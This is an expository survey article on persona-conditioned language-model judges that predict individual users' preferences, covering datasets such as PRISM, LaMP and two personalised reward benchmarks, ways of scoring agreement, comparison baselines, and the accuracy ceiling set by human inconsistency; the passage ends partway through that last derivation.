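# Persona-conditioned language-model judges and how well they predict individual preferences

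## What a persona-conditioned judge is asked to do

A persona-conditioned judge is a language model that is given a text about one person, called a persona, and predicts how that person would judge an AI system's response. The persona may include attributes such as age and country, the person's own account of what they want from an AI system, or choices they made earlier. Developers of chatbots that adapt to individual users rely on these judges to test the chatbots, and sometimes to train them, without asking the users.

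In the most common version, the judge receives a persona, a request and two responses, and predicts which response the person would prefer. The requests are usually subjective, because a persona should not affect which of two answers to an arithmetic problem is better. In other versions, the judge scores a single response. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, added "neutral" as a possible verdict and had the judge predict first whether the person would have a preference and then, if so, which response they would prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had the judge rank four whole conversations from best to worst.

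### Ordinary judges and reward models

Persona-conditioned judging builds on an older practice, in which one language model grades the output of another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The paper's standard prompt contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to act as "an impartial judge", weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. In a variant, the model scores a single answer from 1 to 10.

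That prompt contains nothing about the user except the question. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) put a user profile above the question and replaced the list of qualities with a single criterion, the response "that the user would most likely prefer". A verdict is then correct only if it matches that user's preference. An impartial judge may reasonably rank a thorough answer above a curt one, but a persona-conditioned judge makes a mistake if it does so for a user who likes curt answers.

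A reward model does a similar job by another route. It is a model that developers train on a large number of human choices until it gives each response a number, and they then use the number to train chatbots. A common training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The best-fitting lead for A is then about 0.4, whether every rater was unsure or the raters formed two groups with firm preferences. This matters little when a system serves an average user, but a system meant to serve each group differently needs the information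 about individual preferences that the scores leave out.

Researchers have to train a reward model to take the person into account, but a language model used as a judge needs only a different prompt. This largely explains why researchers adopted personas for judging so quickly.

### From persona to verdict

Kirk and colleagues print the record of one participant in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The record describes him in three ways, which match the three kinds of content that personas usually contain.

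- His **demographic profile** puts him between 55 and 64, male, retired, never married, with a vocational education and English as his native language.
- His **stated preferences** are a short text in his own words. He believes that people are stronger in unity and more likely to reach their goals when they work together.
- His **preference history** is the set of responses he chose and rejected in earlier conversations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, condensed it together with the rest of his record into a profile. According to that profile he favours concise, factual, neutral responses and tends to reject wordy or opinionated ones.

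The rest of the example is fictional. Suppose he asks a chatbot whether his town should close its main shopping street to cars. Response A describes the likely effects on traffic, shops and air quality in three sentences and takes no side. Response B is longer, argues for closing the street, and suggests that he organise his neighbours to petition the council.

With only the demographic profile, the judge has almost no relevant information, so it can only rely on a stereotype about retired men and cars or pick whichever response looks better in general. Dong and colleagues call this condition persona sparsity, meaning that the persona contains nothing relevant to the choice at hand. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. The man's statement about teamwork weakly suggests that he would prefer response B, while his history suggests response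 A. The verdict for the same man and question may therefore depend on which part of his record the experimenter put in the prompt.

A persona-conditioned judge receives a description of a person and two responses, and predicts which response that person prefers. The experimenter compares the prediction with the person's actual choice, which the judge never receives. The prediction is correct only if the two match, however sensible the judge's reasoning. Over many people and many pairs, the share of correct predictions is the judge's pairwise accuracy, which would be about 50% if the judge guessed at random.

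Experimenters shuffle the order of the responses because language models can favour one for its position in the prompt. They also have to keep the test answers out of the persona. If the man's history already contained his verdict on the shopping street, the judge would be copying it. To prevent this, He et al. divided each person's 100 judgments into 40 that could go into the prompt and 60 for testing.

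Each kind of content comes in several forms. The demographic profile that Dong and colleagues drew from PRISM has nine attributes, including race, religion, employment status and country of birth. Stated preferences can be instructions to an AI system ("be brief, don't lecture me") or, as with the retired man, general convictions that may not bear on chatbots. A history can enter the prompt as raw examples or as a summary. One prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) combines a user's self-description with responses the user preferred earlier, while one in *EpiPersona* (2026) gives the judge a written preference profile. A study by He and colleagues also added people's spoken explanations of their past choices, on the grounds that a label alone records the choice but not the reasons for it.

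The experimenter can let a judge abstain, for instance by asking for a certainty score with each verdict and discarding verdicts below a threshold. Dong and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for persona sparsity. Abstaining is different from declaring a tie, which predicts that the person would like both responses about equally. When a judge abstains, the person may still have a strong preference that the persona does not reveal. With only the retired man's age and schooling to work from, abstaining would be the better choice.

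### Whose verdict counts

The man's own choice is a first-person label, a verdict from the person whose preference the judge is trying to predict. Researchers can also show his persona to somebody else and ask what he would probably prefer. That gives a third-person judgment, and it remains one whether the guess comes from a human or from a model. A hired annotator who reads "retired, vocational education, never married" has the same evidence as the judge and can fall for the same stereotype. If annotator and judge agree, they may simply share a mistake. Third-person annotation is nonetheless a common way to evaluate personalised dialogue systems, and Dong and colleagues point out that researchers treat it as a gold standard although its effectiveness is underexplored. They reserve that status for first-person labels. (People do not always agree with themselves either, which limits how well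 any judge can do.)

Predicting a particular person also differs from role-playing a type of person, though the field's vocabulary makes this confusing. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, and personalisation, where the persona belongs to the user the model is trying to serve. It classes model judges as role-playing because an ordinary judge plays a part, such as the impartial judge or the critic.

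Prompts for persona-conditioned judges differ in whether they ask the model to role-play the user. Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a participant in an evaluation and gave it a real participant's profile and preferences as its own. The prompt in *EpiPersona* refers to the user in the third person. Both prompts are meant to elicit a particular user's preference, so the wording is a poor guide to which task a judge is performing.

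Persona-conditioned judges differ in an important way: for some, a real person exists who could contradict the verdict, and for others, nobody does. *LLMRouter* (2026) is a clear example of the second kind. It uses preferences to train a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a request. To produce those preferences, DeepSeek-V3.1 received one of 200 short descriptions from PersonaHub, such as a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy who volunteers in hospice care. It then compared answers from two models, and its verdict went into the training data as the user's preference. This procedure makes verdicts vary with the description, which may be all a developer needs to build a router that responds to different users. But because the nurse is fictional, the data cannot show whether a real retired nurse in Italy would have chosen the same answer.

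### Why researchers build them

Asking people which responses they prefer is slow and expensive. For an experiment in September 2025, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 people who had contributed to PRISM about two years earlier. They spent 52 minutes on average comparing four models, at £12 an hour, or roughly £5,500 in total pay. That is not a large sum for one experiment, but the verdicts apply only to those four models. When a developer changes a model and no one has judged the new responses, a persona-conditioned judge can evaluate them the same afternoon.

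An ordinary judge would be just as quick, but it applies a single standard, and for many requests people do not share one. Even a judge that matches the consensus can be wrong about a particular person. In open-ended evaluation, where annotators apply different criteria to the same text, He and colleagues argue that disagreement is often meaningful rather than noise. They hope that predictions for individuals will also help with auditing by showing whose views an evaluation leaves out.

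Kirk and colleagues note that personalisation is now a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. The quality of a personalised response depends on the person it was meant for, and an impartial judge cannot take that into account.

### How the method spread

The case for ordinary judges rested on how often they agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to a set of 80 questions called MT-bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, agreed with the raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Agreement was similar with votes from the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models.

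A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because the study defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen human give the same verdict on a random question. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on a question. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always answers A agrees with a random person 80% of the time, even though it is wrong about every member of the minority. High agreement in this sense is good evidence that a model can stand in for the average rater, but it gives very little evidence about whether the model can tell one rater from another.

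Personalisation researchers still adopted the method, and *Persona-judge* (2025) describes it as widely used for evaluating personalised language models. In a June 2024 preprint, Dong and colleagues objected that researchers had adopted it "often without adequate validation". They noted that the role-playing in MT-bench involved only simple roles, such as a doctor, whereas personalisation research used personas based on demographics, self-descriptions and past interactions. They compared the judges' answers with those of the people described and found less agreement than earlier work had assumed.

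They recommended collecting more first-person labels, and using judges that report their certainty where such labels are missing, rather than abandoning the method. The practice they criticised was still common two years later, when Kirk and colleagues wrote that published research typically tests methods for learning a user's preferences on simulated users instead of the people those methods are for.

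## Datasets that record what individual people preferred

Testing a persona-conditioned judge requires knowing which response a person preferred, and datasets differ widely in how they establish this. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people read chatbot responses and rated them or chose a winner. LaMP uses other things people did as evidence of their taste, such as the stars they gave a product or the headline they wrote for an article. In Personalized RewardBench, a language model wrote one answer to suit a person and another that left out what they wanted, and the person saw neither. An accuracy of 75% therefore means something different on each dataset, and on some of them a judge can reach it without knowing anything about the person.

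### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. In November and December 2023, participants filled in a survey, then talked to chatbots and rated their replies, which took 70 minutes on average. Each rating has an anonymous participant ID, so researchers can connect it to the same person's survey answers, conversations and other ratings.

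The survey covers most of what an experimenter might put in a persona: age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants also wrote two short texts. The researchers call one a "constitution", and its instructions began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave". Kirk and colleagues, who later returned to some of the same people for PRISM-X, say it is two to five sentences long. The other text describes the participant's values and guiding principles in life and need not mention AI.

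Participants also used sliders to rate how much various qualities of an AI system mattered to them. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful responses (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100), so those ratings reveal little about any individual. Opinions differed much more on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, where the average was 54 and ratings spread widely on both sides.

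The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a topic on which people around them disagree. The participant wrote the opening message, up to four of 21 language models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest rating continued the conversation, and at each later turn it produced two replies for the participant to rate. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

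Most judges compare two replies, and ratings convert easily into pairs. Four rated replies make six pairs, and in each pair the person preferred the reply they scored higher. A small gap on a 100-point slider may mean little, so experimenters set a threshold. Dong and colleagues treated gaps of 10 points or less as ties. They also used only the opening turns, where the replies come from different models. In later turns, both replies come from the same model and are more alike in style and content.

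PRISM is useful for studying individual preferences because its participants disagreed a lot. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when they asked nearly the same question. One group of such questions, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. In the US sample, the most popular model came first in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

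After each conversation, participants also rated the reasons for their choice, using the same qualities as in the survey. These ratings correlated only weakly with the same people's survey answers. The researchers suggest that the conversation topic, the models or the task design might explain this. A person's survey answers alone therefore give a judge weak evidence about what that person will choose.

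PRISM has several limits as a test of judges. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying the ratings, so PRISM contains little evidence on whether someone wants a long, thorough answer or a short one. Participants completed an average of 5.3 conversations each, which leaves a judge only a handful to learn from once an experimenter sets some aside for testing.

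Participants wrote their own opening messages, so hardly any two of them rated the same replies. An experimenter can check whether a judge predicted one person's choice, but usually not whether most other people would have chosen the same reply. The participants came from 75 countries, but the sample as a whole skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Within the sample, the researchers matched two groups of 300 to the UK and US censuses by age, gender and ethnicity.

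### PersonalRewardBench

Many PRISM pairs barely test how well a judge uses information about the person, because one reply would seem better to most people. Dong and colleagues removed refusals, which people generally rate low, and still found that the preferred reply was often evident without a persona.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced SynthesizeMe, a method that infers a persona from past choices. They also published PersonalRewardBench, a selection of data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena that they filtered to try to remove easy pairs. Their Arena data consisted of 33,000 conversations with 13,383 users. From PRISM, they formed every possible pair of responses at every turn and dropped pairs with scores less than 10 points apart.

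They then applied three filters. First, they kept only people with at least five preference pairs, since a judge cannot learn much from fewer. Next, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate how much room each request left for personalisation, in order to weed out requests with one right answer. Finally, they ran five language-model judges on the remaining pairs and kept those on which the judges strongly disagreed, reasoning that such pairs are probably controversial or a matter of opinion.

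| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People before filtering | 13,383 | 1,500 |
| People after filtering | 131 | 723 |
| Conversations after filtering | 1,338 | 3,897 |
| Preference pairs after filtering | 1,338 | 16,705 |
| Median pairs per person | 7 | 22 |

About 1% of the Arena users remained in the dataset, probably mostly because few people there vote more than once or twice. PRISM's median of 22 pairs per person overstates how much more data it has per person, because the six pairs from one opening turn come from only four ratings and the median participant has five conversations left. The test group consists of 89 of the Arena users and 378 of the PRISM participants.

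The last filter pushes untrained judges' accuracy towards 50% by construction, which affects how any result on this benchmark should be read. If the five judges split three to two on every remaining pair, then either two or three of them picked the reply that the person preferred each time. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, however well they did on the full data. Another judge that tends to make similar choices will score in roughly the same range.

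Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, reached 56.7% accuracy on the Arena pairs and 54.4% on the PRISM pairs with no information about the person. Two smaller Llama models scored between 51.7% and 54.2%. These figures do not measure how often judges are right in ordinary use, and they are not comparable with accuracy on unfiltered PRISM.

The filter also keeps pairs that are hard for reasons unrelated to personal taste. Judges may split because two replies are about equally good, or because which one is better depends on a fact the judges get wrong. A persona cannot help much in either case. The 10-point threshold should remove some of the near-ties from PRISM, but Arena users gave no scores, so that half of the benchmark has no similar threshold. PersonalRewardBench works well for comparing methods on pairs where general quality offers little help.

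### Survey answers, essays and posts

Besides PRISM, Dong and colleagues tested judges on three datasets that contain no choices between chatbot responses, so they had to turn each dataset into questions with two possible answers.

**OpinionQA** comes closest to recording a preference. It contains 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel survey, together with respondents' answers and demographics. Dong and colleagues picked one two-option question from each of its 15 topics and sampled 200 respondents per question. The judge was given up to ten of a respondent's attributes, including party, ideology and income, and predicted their answer. Each answer is the respondent's own, and OpinionQA has the advantage over PRISM that many people answered the same question. But the judge predicts an opinion on a public issue, and people may well like a chatbot response that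 they disagree with.

**Empathetic Conversations** contains 1,000 essays that people wrote in reaction to news articles, with the writers' demographics and personality scores. The judge was given two essays about the same article and had to pick the one written by the person described in the persona, so the task tests authorship rather than preference. The articles were chosen to evoke empathy and are mostly grim, so different people wrote similar things.

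**Personal Reddit** contains 500 samples of Reddit posts labelled with attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. It was created to test whether language models can infer such attributes from text. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school is probably in their late forties. No two users answered the same question, so Dong and colleagues paired each person's post with one by a user with a similar profile and again asked who had written which. The answer is often obvious from one of the posts. The task is closer to checking whether a text is consistent with a description, and Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that it measures personalisation.

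### LaMP

In *LaMP* (2023), Salemi, Mysore and colleagues assembled seven tasks from things that people had written, rated or tagged online and in emails. The name stands for Language Model Personalization. Three tasks ask for a label:

- which of two papers a researcher will cite,
- which of 15 tags a user will give a film,
- how many stars, from one to five, a customer gave a product.

The other four require text output: a news headline, a research paper title, an email subject line, and a tweet rewritten in the user's style.

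In every task, the persona is a record of the same person's earlier work, which LaMP calls a profile. For product ratings, the profile contains the customer's other Amazon reviews with their star ratings. These profiles average 188 reviews because the researchers kept only people who had written at least 100. For headlines, the profile contains a journalist's other articles with their headlines. Most profiles were too long for the models of 2023, so a search program picked the items most relevant to the current input and put only those in the prompt.

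The choice of profile items made a large difference. FlanT5-base, a small Google model trained to predict a researcher's citations, scored 51.8% with no profile, about what guessing would give. It scored 59.8% with one random paper by that researcher, 68.8% with the most relevant paper, and 73.4% with several well-chosen ones.

Predicting a citation resembles judging in form, since the model chooses between two candidates and one is right. But the wrong candidate is usually a paper that a co-author cited and the researcher did not, so the model has to know what the researcher works on, which has little to do with which paper they would think better. The four writing tasks are even less like judging. Each output was scored by the words it shares with the one text the person actually wrote. This measures imitation, and a journalist's own headline is not necessarily the one they or their readers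 would like best.

The product rating task is the clearest case in which the model predicts a person's evaluation, but its input is the customer's own review of the product. A model can predict the rating from "broke after two days, want my money back" with almost no information about who wrote it. Accordingly, the profile lowered FlanT5-base's average error only slightly, from 0.275 stars to 0.246. Salemi and colleagues concede that the task is not entirely realistic, because real reviews usually come with a rating attached. To resemble a persona-conditioned judge, a model would have to predict the rating from a description of the product before the customer had said anything about it.

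LaMP is still heavily used. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls it "the standard testbed for prompt-level LLM personalization" and uses six of its seven tasks, leaving out the email task because the emails are not public. Good results on LaMP show that a method extracts useful information from a person's past, but they are only indirect evidence that it would predict which of two responses the person prefers.

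### LaMP-QA

Salemi and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the usual scores for generated text ignore the user. A successor, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), addresses this weakness. It uses questions that people had posted with a longer explanation of what they wanted to know and why. The questions fall under arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture.

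A model that answers such a question receives the question and the person's earlier posts, including the explanations in those posts, but not the explanation that belongs to the current question. The criteria for a good answer, about five per question in the test set, come from that hidden explanation. *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes these criteria as the aspects that the user expects an answer to address, and uses them only for evaluation.

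According to *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025), a language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, and the final score is the average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that earns 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on five criteria gets 0.5. Salemi and Zamani found that giving models the person's earlier posts improved performance by up to 39%.

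The criteria in LaMP-QA come from the asker's own words, which makes them much better evidence than a stranger's guess. They are still stated preferences, though, and an answer could cover all five points in a tone the asker strongly dislikes. The dataset doesn't record whether the asker liked any particular answer, so it has no chosen and rejected responses for testing a judge.

### Personalized RewardBench

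*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made such pairs artificially. (PersonalRewardBench is a separate, competing benchmark.) For each of 2,830 LaMP-QA questions, each from a different person, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts contained the question and the person's past posts. The prompt for the "chosen" answer also listed the criteria as things the person expected to see, while the prompt for the "rejected" answer listed them as things the person did not expect and the model should avoid.

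Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored each one from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the criteria. The team regenerated answers that drew complaints, 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The final pairs differ as the researchers intended, with chosen answers scoring between 4.84 and 4.93 on the criteria, depending on the domain, and rejected answers between 1.44 and 1.49.

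The chosen answers were also rated more helpful than the rejected ones, although Ma and colleagues write that the two have equally high general quality. In their own ratings, chosen answers averaged at least 4.89 for helpfulness in every domain, while rejected answers averaged between 4.30 and 4.55. A judge could use that gap to pick the chosen answer without knowing who asked.

The paper's worked example shows how this happens. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" One of the criteria is communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation about changing direction. The rejected answer, which had to avoid the topic, advises the student to shift towards more interesting material. Most readers would mark it down for not answering whether to tell the supervisor.

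#### Accuracy without a profile

In the main experiment, the models received only the question and the two answers, without a profile. Most models scored well above the accuracy of about 50% that would be expected if preferences between the answers depended only on personal taste.

| Accuracy (%) | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, function words only | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
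| GPT-5.1, no profile | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no profile | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no profile | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given the criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

The peak of 75.94% is better understood as a baseline, because these models had nothing to personalise with. A judge that does receive a persona has to beat about 76% before the persona can be credited. Ma and colleagues present the figure as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation, which is hard to accept for the same reason. In an appendix, they explain the high scores much as the doctoral student's case suggests. Personal criteria partly overlap with what everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice.

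The researchers also tested whether style alone could identify the chosen answer. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", could tell chosen from rejected answers up to 65% of the time. They conclude that style is not a reliable shortcut, but 65% is well above chance for a classifier with no information about what either answer discusses, even though it had training examples from the benchmark and the judges did not. Their paraphrasing test is more reassuring, because the average accuracy of six reward models moved by at most 2.1 percentage points when another model reworded every answer. This suggests that those models were probably responding to content.

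The bottom row of the table shows how Gemini-3-Flash scored when given the true criteria. This was more than 20 points above the best score without a profile, and Ma and colleagues say the gap corresponds to personal preferences. The gap shows that the pairs are consistent with the criteria used to write them, but not that anyone could infer those criteria from a person's past posts, as a persona-conditioned judge would have to do. Some of what the doctoral student wanted may appear only in the hidden explanation.

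#### Accuracy with a profile

Adding a person's ten most relevant past posts to the input as a raw profile lowered average accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary reward models were trained on pairs of questions and answers, without old posts about other topics.

They had more success when they trained a separate model, a planner, to read the question and the person's past posts and write down what the person would probably want from an answer. The reward models then received these predicted criteria instead of the posts. This made up for the loss and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile. The posts evidently contain some useful information, but it first has to be turned into a statement about the current question.

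Training judges to use a profile gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a written summary of each user, and tested them in all three domains. The summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, but in only 5 of 15 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A plain Bradley–Terry model on the smaller Llama, without the summary, was the most accurate in every domain, at 69% to 71%. The researchers report that the Bradley–Terry version without the summary still received some other context about the user, so the comparison is not entirely clean.

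#### Does the benchmark predict anything further?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that do well on the benchmark are more useful in practice. A small model wrote 16 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and a larger model scored the pick against the person's criteria. The resulting ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the benchmark's ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.37 when they instead used the reward models to train the small model. Rankings from the Arena and PRISM halves of PersonalRewardBench had correlations of no more than 0.14.

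The researchers overstate their results when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor of practical performance. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark ranked the most useful reward model first, so it scored well on measures that emphasise the top of the list. But it ranked the smallest model in the InternLM2 series last, and that model came second in both practical tests.

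An artificial pair of answers can isolate one preference of one person, but its label still comes from the procedure that wrote the answers. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues instead used recorded choices. They collected cases in which a person's choice went against the community's, which a judge that only predicts the majority preference would get wrong. From these cases they identified six factors that seem to drive such departures, and they built a benchmark of 1,985 user profiles around those factors.

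## How agreement with a person is scored

A judge's accuracy depends on how well it predicts both what most people like and where one person differs from them. Only the second requires a persona, so high accuracy alone does not show that the judge can tell one person from another.

Scoring against individuals can change a result a lot, even for ordinary classifiers. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated each annotator's stable opinions from how consistently they labelled items, then compared a model's predictions with those opinions. For toxic comment detection, the model's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

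### Scores for pairs, ties and rankings

Pairwise accuracy, the usual score for pairs of responses, depends on how researchers average it. Suppose a judge is right on 72 of one person's 90 pairs and on 4 of another person's 10. Pooling the pairs gives 76%, while averaging the two people's scores (80% and 40%) gives 60%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) computed accuracy for each PRISM participant and then averaged across participants, leaving out pairs with equal ratings. Averaging by person is better for measuring how well a method predicts a typical person, since people with a lot of data would otherwise dominate the score.

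When people can also answer "neutral", researchers can report three-way accuracy, the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same verdict. Random guessing gives 33%, but one verdict is often more common than the others. In He and colleagues' harmlessness task, annotators answered "neutral" 44% of the time, so a judge that always answered "neutral" would score 44%. A three-way accuracy of 50% is a modest result on that task, whereas a pairwise accuracy of 50% is what random guessing would give.

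For rankings, a common score is Kendall's tau, which also counts pairs. Four responses form six pairs. If the judge and the person put C of those pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. If a person ranks four chatbots W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. If there are no ties, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of pairs in the same order, here 83%. Kirk and colleagues also reported how often the judge identified the person's favourite of the four, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

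*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that raw agreement can overestimate reliability and makes a case for correcting it for chance. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each picked verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Kappa solves the "neutral" problem, because a judge that always answers "neutral" gets 0. But a judge can still score above 0 by relying on tastes that most people share. When experimenters shuffle the responses, A and B are each correct about half the time, so p_e is about 0.5. A judge that picks the majority's favourite for everyone, and is right 70% of the time, then gets a kappa of about 0.4.

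### Accuracy where the person disagrees with the majority

It is more informative to score a judge separately on deviation items, the items on which the person disagrees with the majority of other raters. Overall accuracy A is then

A = (1 − d)·a_c + d·a_d

where d is the share of deviation items, a_d is accuracy on them, and a_c is accuracy on all other items. The following judges are invented, and each faces a choice between two responses with d = 0.30.

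| Invented judge | a_c | a_d | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the majority | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Bold judge | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Cautious judge | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bold judge's overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.73, only three percentage points better than always predicting the majority, which gets every deviation item wrong. The cautious judge has the same overall accuracy but gets nine in ten deviation items wrong, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to find out what unusual users think.

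Predicting the majority answer for everyone would also misrepresent the group in this example, making a population that splits 70 to 30 look unanimous on every question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes which improve individual agreement can also make the distribution of simulated answers match the real one less closely.

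A coin toss has the highest a_d in the table, so accuracy on deviation items means little without a_c. Even with both figures, a judge that has no information about individuals can seem to predict their preferences, because people deviate most on close questions, where the judge is also likely to be uncertain about the majority response. Suppose half of the questions split people 90 to 10, and the judge always picks the popular response. The other half split people 60 to 40, and there the judge picks at random. It gets 80% of the ordinary items and 40% of the deviation items right. To find out whether a persona helps, an experimenter has to run the same judge with and without it and check whether a_d is higher with the persona.

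The person's own vote should not count towards the majority. On a question that splits a population 60 to 40, 40% of people hold the less popular view. In panels of three that include the person, only 24% would appear to deviate on average, because each person's vote helps make their own view the majority. Finding a majority also requires several verdicts on the same item. PRISM rarely has these, so researchers have to use a pooled baseline instead.

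### What to compare the judge with

A claim that a judge predicts individuals needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation for its accuracy.

| Comparison | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same judge without a persona | The judge would have been as accurate anyway |
| The same judge with another person's persona | Any extra text or examples would have helped as much |
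| The majority answer on each item | The judge only predicts what most people chose |
| The person's own most frequent answer | The judge only picks up a habit, such as often answering "neutral" |
| A pooled baseline | The judge only predicts general taste |

He and colleagues ran versions of the first four with PersonaJudge.

Swapping personas is an easy way to test whether information about a person helps a judge predict their preferences. If the judge is just as accurate with a stranger's persona, that information contributed nothing. The result depends on which stranger is chosen. A judge that relies on nationality alone may do worse when a Brazilian's persona replaces a Dane's. Using the persona of another Dane of the same age and sex can show whether the judge uses anything beyond those attributes. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to a statistical test of whether people's stated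 priorities matched measured features of the responses they rated highly. They randomly reassigned the priorities among participants 1,000 times, and the correct pairings did not give reliably stronger results than the random ones (p = 0.17).

A judge can predict a person's verdicts less accurately than the majority answer does, even when the right persona improves its predictions. The majority answer is based on other people's verdicts on the same item, which the judge is never given.

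Always predicting a person's most frequent answer is a useful baseline when the answers have a fixed meaning, such as "neutral" or "four stars". It is useless for shuffled pairs, because "A" is a different kind of response each time. The baseline for pairs should instead predict a habit, such as choosing the longer response. For example, in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) study, 87 people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to memories about them and one without. A language-model judge that received the memories predicted clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy, close to the accuracy of always predicting the more common choice.

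Pooled baselines are often the hardest to beat. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to many PRISM participants' ratings, using features of the responses such as length and relevance, the model that wrote each response and its position on the screen. It ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of personal information, including demographics, stated priorities, written feedback and the person's other ratings, but the largest gain was 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible pooled one, still without personal information, gained 1.11 points. Someone comparing a personalised version of the flexible model with the original linear one could easily attribute to personal information a gain that came from better modelling of general taste.

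These were statistical models with a median of six conversations per person, so a language model might extract more from the same records. But the same researchers' earlier paper, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), gives little reason to assume that it would. They prompted four language models with demographic profiles to predict individuals' answers to two large social surveys. None of the models beat the strongest baseline the researchers had fitted to human data without a language model.

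Whether personal information appears to help can also depend on how agreement is measured. When Chen and colleagues estimated how much each participant cared about each response feature, they predicted ratings slightly more accurately but ranked the responses no more accurately. These estimates would therefore not help a judge that only picks the better of two responses.

### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

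Even a judge with a perfect model of a person's taste would disagree with some of their recorded choices, because people do not always choose the same way twice. Researchers can estimate how often their choices change with a retest, in which people judge the same pairs again.

Suppose a person has a fixed preference in every pair but records the wrong choice with probability e. Assume that e is below one half and the same for all pairs, and that errors on different occasions are independent. Two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability r of repeating a choice is

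r = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2

The best possible judge always predicts the real preference, and it agrees with the recorded choice with probability 1 − e. The ceiling is therefore

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

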